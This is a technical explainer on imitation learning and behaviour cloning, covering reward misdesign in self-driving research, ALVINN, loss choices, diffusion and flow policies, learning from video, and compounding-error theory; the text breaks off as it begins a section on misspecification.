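# Imitation learning and behaviour cloning: training an agent from demonstrations instead of a stated objective

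## Showing an agent what to do instead of stating a goal

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to perform a task from recordings of someone else performing it, without anyone writing down the goal. The person, program or model that the agent copies is the demonstrator. Each recorded run is a demonstration, which lists what the demonstrator observed and did at every step. Researchers also use the terms "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning". In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) treat all three as names for the same general framework.

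The driving simulator in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates the basic terms. The agent drives a car on a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Ten times a second, it receives an observation and picks an action. In a world this simple, the observation can be just the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The actions are steering to the left, middle or right lane, or driving off the road on the left or right. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one run, so two minutes of driving has a horizon of 1,200.

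Imitation learning resembles ordinary prediction, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. IEEE's *Imitation learning* explains that it differs because every action changes what the agent will observe later. For example, a car that moves left will have the left lane's traffic in front of it a second later.

### Why a goal is hard to write down

The standard alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a score after each one, and adjusts its policy to raise the total. The score comes from a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step. If s stands for the state of the road and a for the action, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total:

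$$J(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The designer has to express everything they care about in the reward function R. For driving, that includes a safe following distance, room for pedestrians, a reasonable speed, not too many lane changes, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and exactly how to weigh these against each other. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but still could not confidently write such a function. Describing the goal in English does not help much either. A driver might say that she is maximising her personal happiness, and that may well be true, but the designer would still have to define happiness as a function of lanes and distances.

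Engineers who write reward functions often get them wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the drive that crashes the higher total.

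They then calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving score the same as staying parked under each function. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine comes from a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. The calculations also apply to the functions as written and do not measure how often the trained cars crashed. Still, they show how much a plausible formula can differ from what its designer presumably wanted.

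Some of this leniency has a reason. If the penalty for a crash is heavy, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that its best option is never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could raise the penalty gradually as the agent improves, or start with a policy that already drives well enough. Demonstrations are an obvious source for such a policy, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes imitation as a way either to speed up a robot's training or to do all of it.

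Demonstrating a behaviour avoids having to assign weights to competing goals. An adult can teach a teenager to drive by taking the wheel and driving. IEEE lists driving, surgery and dexterous grasping as tasks in which people can show acceptable performance more easily than they can score it. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, points out that learning from human demonstrations also reduces the risk of exploration, because the robot does not have to learn by trial and error which movements break things.

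### Three uses of a demonstration

Suppose someone has recorded an hour of good driving. The most direct way to use the recording is to copy the actions. Behaviour cloning takes the demonstrator's action at each moment as the correct response to that observation and fits a policy to reproduce it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the training as minimising a loss, which measures the discrepancy between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, averaged over the demonstrations. The agent does not have to drive during training, and the method does not involve working out the demonstrator's goals. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes the aim as replicating the behaviour as closely as possible, whatever those goals might be.

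A different approach lets the agent practise until its behaviour resembles the recording. The agent drives, usually in simulation, and an algorithm scores how similar its run is to the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning then raises that score. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to tell the demonstrator's runs from the agent's, and its output serves as the reward. This can work even when the recording shows only how the car moved and omits the steering commands. The field uses its terms loosely, and the survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) reserves the phrase "learning from demonstrations" for this case, leaving out behaviour cloning. The reward measures likeness to the recording and doesn't define good driving.

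Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). Abbeel and Ng solve a version of it by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "the car has just hit another car" or "the car is in the right lane". Their algorithm measures how often each feature occurs in the demonstration, then looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far. It trains a new policy on those weights and repeats the search until the demonstrator's lead is small.

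To test this, one of the two authors drove the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The driver put avoiding collisions first in the "nice" style and hit as many cars as possible in the "nasty" one. The algorithm reproduced each style recognisably. The weight it gave to collisions was about −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one.

Those weights set inverse reinforcement learning apart because they give it a stated objective, which a person can read and another agent can optimise. The objective may also remain useful in conditions different from the demonstrator's. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how reliably actions have their intended effect, probably makes a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function still applies.

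That argument depends on having found the right reward function, but several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, as CeSIA notes. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's true reward. They guarantee only performance close to the demonstrator's in the environment where the algorithm was run. If the inferred weights are wrong in a way that did not show on the original highway, the error carries over when they are used on a new one.

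### ALVINN and its successors

The best-known early system is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a modified Chevy van, the Navlab. The first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads, although people often remember ALVINN as a network that copied a human driver. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training it on 1,200 of these pictures, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new simulated pictures, the network came within two steps of the correct turn, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

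Pomerleau already wanted to train the network on a person's driving, but he foresaw that a network shown only accurate driving would have no examples of how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake.

The next version was the first to learn from a human demonstrator. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reports that a person drove the van at about four miles per hour for roughly five minutes while the network trained on the current camera image and the person's steering direction. Afterwards the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt access road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and drove for up to half a mile in each setting.

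Pomerleau had foreseen that a person who drove well, down the middle of the road, would record no examples of getting back to the middle. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared off-centre, and adjusted the steering direction to match. The fourteen extra steering directions for each image came from geometry and the programmer's knowledge of where on the road the van belonged, not from the driver. In that sense, Pomerleau added a small piece of stated goal by hand to teach ALVINN its most important lesson, how to recover.

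Gaps in the demonstrations cause what researchers now call compounding error, in which a cloned agent's small mistakes take it into unfamiliar situations where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

Others soon applied the idea beyond driving. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, used log files from a flight simulator to build a decision tree, which they turned into an autopilot that had to follow a strict flight plan. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the general method, in which a learning program produces a control strategy from the logged data of skilled operators. They also admit that the early clones were brittle and hard to understand.

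Robot arms are now a major use of behaviour cloning. The demonstrations are recordings of camera images, the robot's joint positions and the commands it received, often from a person operating it remotely. *LeRobot* describes cloning as increasingly common in building robot foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tasks, and sometimes many robot bodies, before being adapted to a particular job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that these models have become the default for robot manipulation. Cloning is only one of the methods used to build them. Some developers pretrain in simulation at huge scale, and others derive actions from models that generate video.

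Developers of game-playing agents have used recordings of human play to begin training their systems, according to IEEE. When the agent generates text, the prompt serves as the observation and a person's written reply as the action. Supervised fine-tuning, as this step is usually called, uses human examples to teach a general-purpose text generator to follow instructions. CeSIA classes it as imitation learning.

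### What it means to match a demonstrator

In all these cases the developer hopes that the agent will match its demonstrator, and the word can mean several things. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that some tasks call for the demonstrator's exact path while others need only a similar result. Behaviour cloning aims at something narrower and easier to measure: a policy matches the demonstrations in an environment when it agrees closely with the demonstrator over the situations that this demonstrator met there. In symbols,

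$$E_{(o,a)\sim d}\left[\ell(\pi(o), a)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where d is the distribution of observations o and actions a that arises when the demonstrator acts in that environment, ℓ is a penalty for disagreement, and ε is some small tolerance. The quantity on the left is the demonstration error. Developers can estimate it by holding back some recordings from training and checking the policy's answers against them.

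Because the demonstration error is an average, it doesn't show where the policy disagrees with the demonstrator. In the two-minute drive with its 1,200 decisions, a policy that agrees with the demonstrator on 99% of them disagrees on twelve, which together last 1.2 seconds. Those twelve may not matter if they are scattered along an empty stretch of road, but they could also all fall in the moment when another car cuts in.

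The definition also depends on the demonstrator, and it does not measure how good the demonstrator's driving is. By this measure, a policy that closely matches the nasty driver is as successful as one that closely matches the nice driver. A second demonstrator on the same highway would meet different situations by driving differently, and so would the first demonstrator on a different highway. In either case d changes, and a policy that matches under the old d may not match under the new one.

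The definition does not cover situations outside d. Suppose two policies both keep to the middle of the road exactly as the driver did, but when the van's wheels are on the verge, one steers back and the other carries straight on into a field. If the driver never touched the verge, both policies have a demonstration error of zero, and no number of further recordings of the same kind would distinguish them. The debate over whether an agent that imitates people is aligned with them is largely about cases like this. The same problem arises when robot hands handle household objects. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI* that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it.

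A cloned policy can still work in new places. After five minutes of instruction, ALVINN also drove parts of the road it had never encountered, in a wide variety of weather. That success depended on the network, the shifted images and the similarity between stretches of road, and Pomerleau had to test the van on the road to find out whether ALVINN could do this.

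## How behaviour cloning fits a policy to demonstrations

Fitting a policy to demonstrations is ordinary supervised learning. Most of the difficulty lies in choices such as what to record, how to score a wrong answer and when to stop training.

### From recordings to training pairs

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. For the robomimic datasets, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people move simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser (*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, 2021). Some were thousands of miles from the server. The tasks ranged from lifting a cube to assembling a small frame and hanging a wrench on it. For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations and the group of six recorded another 300, 50 each.

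Game developers can record the screen together with keyboard and mouse inputs. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, paid people to play particular games to make such recordings. The demonstrator can also be a program. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trained a policy to copy a motion planner that unloads boxes from a simulated truck. Unlike a person, the planner can be run ten times from exactly the same situation to produce ten plans.

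The developer's software then pairs what the demonstrator observed at each moment of a recording with what the demonstrator did next. The observation often includes a short history, and the target is often several upcoming actions, a technique called action chunking. Mandlekar and colleagues trained on 90% of their recordings and held back the rest for validation.

A policy's performance depends on what its observations include, and extra information can make it worse. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the speed of the robot's hand, or the positions and speeds of its joints, to policies that already received the exact positions of objects, success rates fell by 49% to 88% in relative terms. They suspect that the networks overfitted to details the tasks did not require. But removing the camera on the robot's wrist lowered the success rates of image-based policies by up to 43%.

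People also act on what they remember, which a single camera frame does not contain. A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier observations from one step to the next. On a task where two robot arms pass a hammer between them, this kind of memory raised success from 17% to 71%. But on the wrench task, with exact object positions as input, success was lower with memory (19%) than without it (29%).

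### Choosing a loss

When the possible actions form a short list, such as the five steering options on Abbeel and Ng's highway, the policy gives a probability to each one. The standard loss is the negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -E_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

Here D is the set of recorded pairs and θ is the network's adjustable weights. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 100%, about 0.1 if the probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The loss is therefore especially high when the policy gives a very low probability to something the demonstrator did. Each training step takes a small batch of pairs, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. This step is repeated many thousands of times.

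With unlimited data, the policy with the lowest loss chooses each action as often as the demonstrator does. If drivers turn left at a junction 30% of the time, that policy also turns left there 30% of the time.

A steering angle or a joint position can take any value in a range, so the policy cannot simply list the options. The traditional solution is to output a single value and penalise its squared distance from the recorded one:

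$$L(\theta) = E_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

Minimising squared error is equivalent to minimising negative log-likelihood if the policy's output is treated as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot properly represent two distinct good actions in the same situation.

Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead. Half the demonstrators steer left, recorded as −1, and half steer right, recorded as +1. If the policy outputs x, its average loss is

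$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 = x^2 + 1$$

Either correct action, −1 or +1, has an average loss of 2. The lowest possible average loss is 1, at x = 0, but that action drives straight into the obstacle, which no demonstrator did. More recordings or a larger network would only bring the policy closer to 0, because 0 minimises this loss. If three quarters of the demonstrators went right, the minimum would be at +0.5, which might still clip the obstacle.

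The same thing can happen with a robot arm, because several sets of joint angles may put the hand in the same place, while their average puts it somewhere else. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested the problem on a surgical robot that had to grasp a piece of tissue, using demonstrations that showed two ways to do it. The policy trained by regression, which predicted a single value for each action, averaged the two and never succeeded.

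### Representing more than one option

One remedy is to divide the range of actions into bins and train with the negative log-likelihood. If the bins are left, straight and right, the policy minimises its loss at the obstacle by giving them probabilities of ½, 0 and ½. It then samples a bin from these probabilities, so it goes either left or right and avoids the obstacle.

Bins limit precision, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly when an action has several parts. Yue and colleagues let their agent press up to four keys at once. On a keyboard with 50 usable keys, that allows about 250,000 combinations before counting the mouse. Their network therefore chooses one part of the action at a time, taking into account the parts it has already chosen. This way the network can learn which keys are pressed together, but it has to run once for every part.

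A mixture policy keeps the action continuous and outputs several weighted bell curves. At the obstacle, it can centre one curve at −1 and another at +1, with equal weights. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced this kind of output with a single value, success on demonstrations from several operators fell by up to 58% of its former level.

Other designs give the network a random code as an extra input, so that different codes can produce different actions. This works only if the code carries information about which option the demonstrator took. Training usually includes a penalty that limits this information, and Datres and colleagues show that a strong enough penalty removes all of it. They calculate that the default penalty in ACT, a robot policy of this kind, likely leaves the policy with only one option.

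Flow and diffusion models do without bins or a fixed number of curves. They begin with random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. In the flow version described by Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, training takes a recorded action a, some random noise z and a time t between 0 and 1, and blends them:

$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

The network b receives the blend, the time and the observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws new noise as its starting value x at t = 0 and moves a little in the predicted direction, again and again, until t = 1:

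$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\, b_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

Suppose one of these denoising steps at the obstacle is halfway through, with t = 0.5 and x = 0.4. This value could be a noisy version of either action, but +1 is more likely, with a probability of about 83%. The best estimate of the finished action is therefore 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × (−1), or about 0.66. That is about 0.26 from the current value, and half the time is left, so a well-trained network outputs a speed of about 0.53. If the policy takes ten steps in all, this one moves x from 0.40 to about 0.45. As the noise shrinks, the estimate gets closer to +1. A value that starts on the left usually ends at −1.

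The loss is still a squared error and the network still averages, but at each step it averages only over the actions that could plausibly have produced the current noisy value, and the random start has already made one side more likely. Diffusion models work similarly, but their networks usually predict the noise and remove part of it at each step. Chew Chia and colleagues used 100 steps for their diffusion model in one experiment, whereas Pan and colleagues usually used nine for their flow models.

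Starting values very close to 0 remain a weakness. If the network's output changes only gradually with the noise, some of these values will produce actions between the two good ones. Datres and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind and measured its effects on simulated navigation tasks. In two tasks with 16 possible routes each, the flow policies covered all or nearly all of the routes but succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a related problem in simulated driving, where a diffusion policy could go left or right but drove inconsistently through complicated city streets. The paper proposes adding an ordinary regression output during training, which helps the network learn useful image features, and removing it before the car drives.

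### What makes diffusion policies work

Diffusion and flow policies have become popular in robotics, and a common explanation is that they avoid the averaging failure. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks, nearly all in simulation. Most of flow's advantage over regression disappeared when they gave regression the same modern networks, which earlier comparisons had often not done. Flow won by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that require high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

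They also looked for distinct alternative actions for the same observation in the trained flow policies and found none. In the Push-T benchmark, the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can sometimes go round it on either side, but repeated samples from the policy all went to the same side. In another test, they drew 64 actions for each observation and carried out the average, which should fail badly if the actions fall into separate groups. Success fell by only two to four percentage points on the three tasks they tried. They then recorded new demonstrations from a policy that always gives the same action for the same observation, so regression had no conflicting actions to average. Flow still beat regression on the wrench task, by 72% to 64%, though the gap had been wider with the human demonstrations, at 78% to 58%.

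To find out where the advantage came from, Pan and colleagues built a policy with two steps. The first predicts the action, and the second scales that prediction to 90% and uses the result to predict the action again. During training, the second step instead receives the recorded action mixed with a little noise. The policy acts without randomness and would still output 0 at the obstacle, yet it performed about as well as flow across the benchmarks. Adding noise without the second step gave no improvement over regression, and adding the second step without noise made the policy worse.

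Pan and colleagues suggest that the combination helps because it keeps the policy's actions close to the kinds of action the demonstrator took, even in slightly unfamiliar situations. They measured this tendency after disturbing the demonstrator's runs and found it was stronger in the flow and two-step policies than in the regression policy. They do not know why it happens.

The result holds for these benchmarks, which rarely contain situations with more than one option. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct options per situation in five common sets of robot demonstrations, including Push-T, at 1.0 to 1.2. For the tissue-grasping data, where regression failed completely, the estimate was as high as 2.3. Even there, a policy did not have to learn both grasps, since one that had settled on a single grasp during training still succeeded 85% of the time.

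Chew Chia and colleagues explain why a policy may learn only one option from a demonstrator that has several. A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so each observation in the data comes with one action. A large network can memorise these pairs, and the data doesn't show what else the demonstrator might have done. In an artificial task with four valid ranges of action, they trained one diffusion policy on 1,000 observations with one action each, and another on ten observations with 100 actions each. For any observation from its training data, the first policy's valid actions all fell in one range, while the second policy spread its actions evenly over all four. When trained on 100,000 observations with one action each, a policy also learned all four ranges, so the problem comes from sparse data.

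They then applied the idea to unloading the truck, by generating ten plans with the planner at some of the moments it reached. At one such moment with four possible grasps, ten samples from the new policy included three of the grasps, while ten from a policy trained in the usual way all chose the same grasp. This variety helps if a later stage simulates several candidates and chooses the best, or if reinforcement learning will improve the policy afterwards. Collecting the data this way took about 30 times as much computing and requires a demonstrator that can return to the same situation.

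### Video without recorded actions

Many online videos show people playing games, but almost none record which keys the players pressed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call learning from this kind of recording implicit imitation. In Video PreTraining (2022), OpenAI researchers trained a model on a smaller set of recordings with known actions, used it to fill in the missing actions in online Minecraft videos, and then trained a policy on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning.

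The labelling model is called an inverse dynamics model. Its task is easier than the policy's because it can use the frames that follow an action, while the policy has to choose the action before those frames exist. For example, if the view swings left in the following frames, the player probably moved the mouse left.

Yue and colleagues extended this approach from one game to many, most of them simple Roblox games or old MS-DOS titles. They used a commercial image-and-text model to select public videos by title, description and thumbnail, and then to cut out introductions and other scenes without play. The inverse dynamics model then labelled the remaining video with keyboard and mouse actions.

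One experiment compared a policy trained on a tenth of the human-labelled recordings with another trained on the same tenth plus automatically labelled video. The measure was perplexity on held-out human play, which is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood. A perplexity of 1 means the policy predicts every action with certainty, and 2 is as uncertain as a coin toss. The policy trained only on the small dataset reached 1.40 before it began to overfit, and adding the video lowered this to 1.08. A policy trained on all of the human-labelled recordings still did better.

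This is good evidence that inferred actions help a policy predict what people do. It is less clear how much they improve its play, because Yue and colleagues judged play mostly by watching it. They describe their agent as about as good as a novice and worse than a skilled player.

A video of a person's hand contains no commands for a robot's motors, so some robotics researchers use a variant in which the model infers abstract codes for what changed between frames. They train the policy on these codes first and later learn a mapping from the codes to motor commands.

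### The quality of the demonstrations

Mandlekar and colleagues divided their six operators into three pairs by skill and trained separate policies on each pair's 100 demonstrations. The less skilled operators took longer and made more mistakes, such as missed grasps. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on two tasks, moving a drink can into a bin and fitting a square nut over a rod.

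| Demonstrations | Can, without memory | Can, with memory | Nut, without memory | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the worst pair | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| 100 from the middle pair | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| 100 from the best pair | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| 100 from the best and 100 from the worst | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |

Better demonstrators produced better policies in every column. Adding the worst pair's recordings to the best pair's harmed the policies without memory but helped the policies with memory. The mixture was still worse than an equal number of good recordings. On the nut task, the policy with memory succeeded 84% of the time when trained on 200 recordings from one experienced operator.

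The behaviour cloning loss treats every demonstration as correct, including failed ones. In a further test, one operator recorded two runs from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can in the bin in one and throwing it out of the robot's reach in the other. Policies trained on both kinds of run succeeded 64% of the time without memory and 70% with it, although 100 good recordings alone give nearly perfect results with memory. Mandlekar and colleagues also tried methods that use labels marking which runs succeeded, and the best of these reached only 75%.

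Researchers disagree somewhat about whether variety is good even among successful demonstrations. A policy can more easily copy a demonstrator who always does the same thing, and in 2023 Belkhale and colleagues selected demonstrations for consistency to raise the success rate of single attempts. Chew Chia and colleagues instead recorded more of the demonstrator's variety, which also raised the success rate of single attempts in their truck task. The findings are compatible if variety is harmful mainly when the data contain too few examples of each option. However, Chew Chia and colleagues tested only one robot task, in a two-dimensional simulation.

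### When to stop training, and what happens at deployment

Stopping training when the loss on held-out data is lowest, as developers do in most supervised learning, works poorly for behaviour cloning. Mandlekar and colleagues saved their policies at regular intervals during training, gave each saved version 50 attempts at the task in simulation, and reported the best one. Choosing either the version with the lowest held-out loss or the last version instead reduced success by between 10% and 100%, depending on the task.

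The percentages in the table come from the best saved versions, so they somewhat overstate performance. Testing dozens of versions on a real robot would take far too long, so Mandlekar and colleagues used only the final version on a real arm, with 30 attempts per task. It lifted the cube in 97% of attempts, placed the can in 73% and hung up the tool in 3%.

Validation loss estimates demonstration error, so it covers only situations the demonstrator met. Pan and colleagues found about the same validation loss for regression, flow and their two-step policy, even on tasks where regression succeeded much less often.

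The best time to stop training also depends on how the policy will be used. In the truck task, a conventionally trained diffusion policy succeeded about as often after 20,000 training steps as after 100,000, but its actions were less varied after 100,000. The earlier version was therefore better for searching among several candidates.

Once trained, Yue and colleagues' agent chooses an action 20 times a second on one consumer graphics card. At first, the live images it received differed slightly from its training images because only the training videos were compressed, and because the training and playing programs used different functions to resize images. Yue and colleagues corrected the resizing and varied the compression during training to make the policy less dependent on it. Validation loss would not have revealed either problem if the held-out recordings were compressed and resized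 in the same way as the training data.

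## How small errors grow when the cloned agent acts

When a cloned policy acts on its own, its mistakes can take it into situations that the held-out recordings do not cover. Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it acts.

A mistake can lead the clone into situations the demonstrations don't cover. The right response to each situation stays the same, but the demonstrations may not show it, so one mistake makes the next more likely. The execution error, which is how much worse the clone performs than the demonstrator, can then grow much faster than the number of decisions. Theorists have proved, under different conditions, that this error grows with the square of the number of decisions, that it need not grow at all, and that it can grow exponentially.

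### The quadratic bound

The standard theory of supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that this assumption fails when a policy influences its own future inputs, and derived a bound on the resulting loss in performance.

Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation and that each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Let e_t be the probability that the clone would choose a different action at step t of the demonstrator's run, and let e be the average of e_t over the H steps. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it has met the same situations at the same cost. After that, in the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at every step while the demonstrator would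 have paid nothing. A first mistake at step t therefore adds at most H − t + 1 to the cost, and the probability of a first mistake at that step is at most e_t. Adding up the steps gives

$$\text{execution error} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,e_t \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t \;=\; eH^2$$

The extra cost also cannot exceed H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of H and eH², up to a constant. In eH², one factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

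For example, suppose the clone has a probability of 0.001 of making a mistake at every step, and its first mistake costs 1 at that step and at every later one. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(1-0.999^{\,t}\right)$$

This comes to about 4.9 for a run of 100 steps and 18.8 for a run of 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the total. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected totals would be 0.1 and 0.2. In the two-minute drive with 1,200 decisions, a clone that leaves the road for good at its first mistake would be off the road for about 50 of the 120 seconds on average. A test on held-out recordings would show 99.9% agreement with the demonstrator in all of these cases.

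Many real mistakes are less serious. If the clone always recovered within five steps, the expected cost would be at most 0.5 for 100 steps and 1.0 for 200. But the clone may never have learned how to recover. Pomerleau used shifted images to teach ALVINN this skill. Interactive methods such as DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), have the demonstrator label situations that the learner has reached.

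### When the horizon does not matter

The quadratic bound takes a known error rate per step and gives the worst result that rate allows. A developer usually has a certain number of demonstrations and wants to know how well a policy trained on them will perform. For years, theorists bounded the error rate that this number of demonstrations would produce, then put it into the quadratic bound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this method can be much too pessimistic.

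They consider a learner that chooses from a set of policies Π, called the policy class, by minimising the negative log-likelihood, or log loss. If the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here π* is the demonstrator's policy, π̂ is the clone's, J is the expected total reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and R is the range of the total reward. The horizon does not appear in the formula, although it can affect R or |Π|.

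Suppose the class contains a million policies, and each run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, so R is 1. With 1,400 demonstrations, there is at least a 95% chance that the clone's success rate is within ten percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether runs last 100 steps or 10,000. A class with a trillion policies would need only about 2,500 demonstrations, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the class's size. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so they require a measure of the class's complexity other than the number of policies.

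The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. We can follow the demonstrator through a run and check at each step whether the clone would have acted differently, or follow the clone and check whether the demonstrator would have. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability of finding at least one is the same either way. Covariate shift therefore adds nothing to the error if we measure error as the share of runs that contain any disagreement. Each run with a disagreement loses at most R.

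Log loss suits this argument because adding the logarithms of the action probabilities in a run gives the logarithm of their product, so the learner in effect fits the probability of whole runs.

The older calculation has an extra factor of H because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together under these conditions. With runs of 100 steps and an average error rate of 0.001 per step, the clone might be wrong throughout one run in 1,000, or it might make a single mistake in one run in ten. If the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, longer recordings don't lower the error rate per step, but few runs are spoiled. Single mistakes scattered across many runs can spoil more of them, but then many of the recordings will usually contain evidence against the learner's policy.

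Several conditions have to hold for the horizon to drop out:

- **The range of the total reward must stay fixed.** If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. That is still better than growth with its square.
- **The policy must share its parameters across steps.** A network that uses the same weights at every step has a complexity that need not grow with the horizon. If the learner instead chose a separate rule for each of 100 steps from a million candidates, the class would contain 10^600 policies, and the example above would need about 111,000 demonstrations. With separate rules and rewards at every step, the quadratic growth returns, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it in the worst case.
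- **The class must contain the demonstrator's policy.** Otherwise, even unlimited data may leave the clone with an error that depends on the horizon.
- **The demonstrator must be deterministic.** If it sometimes acts at random, the bound generally falls with the square root of n instead of with n.

Log loss is less sensitive to imperfect training than counting wrong actions. When every policy in the class is deterministic and training finds one that fits every recorded action, counting mistakes also gives a bound with no separate horizon term. But if training stops slightly short of the best fit, counting mistakes can multiply the shortfall by the horizon, while log loss does not.

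### Testing the horizon-free result

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training clones on runs of different lengths. They used a neural network as the demonstrator and gave the clone the same network design, so that some setting of the clone's weights would reproduce the demonstrator exactly. The clone started with random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's average total reward was at most 1 for every run length.

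In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure has to walk to the right by moving its joints. In the Atari game Beamrider, the agent destroys enemy ships. The horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of demonstrations, execution error hardly depended on the horizon in Walker2d and fell somewhat with longer runs in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer demonstration contains more examples. The same walking movement, for instance, comes up many more times in 500 steps than in 50.

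In the text experiment, a small language model had to complete a string of round, square and curly brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here, by contrast, longer strings led to more errors for the same number of demonstrations, even though the model shared its parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policy that longer strings require. As indirect evidence, they found that the size of the weights in the demonstrator's network grew with the length of the strings. In a simple driving game with obstacles, both the weights and the execution error grew much less.

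This explanation is consistent with the theory, but the size of the weights is only a rough measure of how hard a policy is to learn. The text result also shows why "horizon-free" does not mean that long tasks are as easy to copy as short ones. Walking for longer mostly repeats the same skill, while closing a longer string of brackets requires keeping track of more brackets.

The choice of loss also affected how well held-out loss predicted reward. During one Walker2d training run with log loss, versions of the policy with lower held-out loss reliably earned more reward. With squared error, some versions had about the same held-out loss but earned very different rewards. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared regression with flow policies.

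### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Outside such experiments, the learner can rarely copy its demonstrator exactly. A human driver may remember a sign that has left the camera's view, while the clone receives only the current frame. Or a developer may train a small model to copy a large one. This is called misspecification, and it means that no policy the learner can represent equals the demonstrator's.

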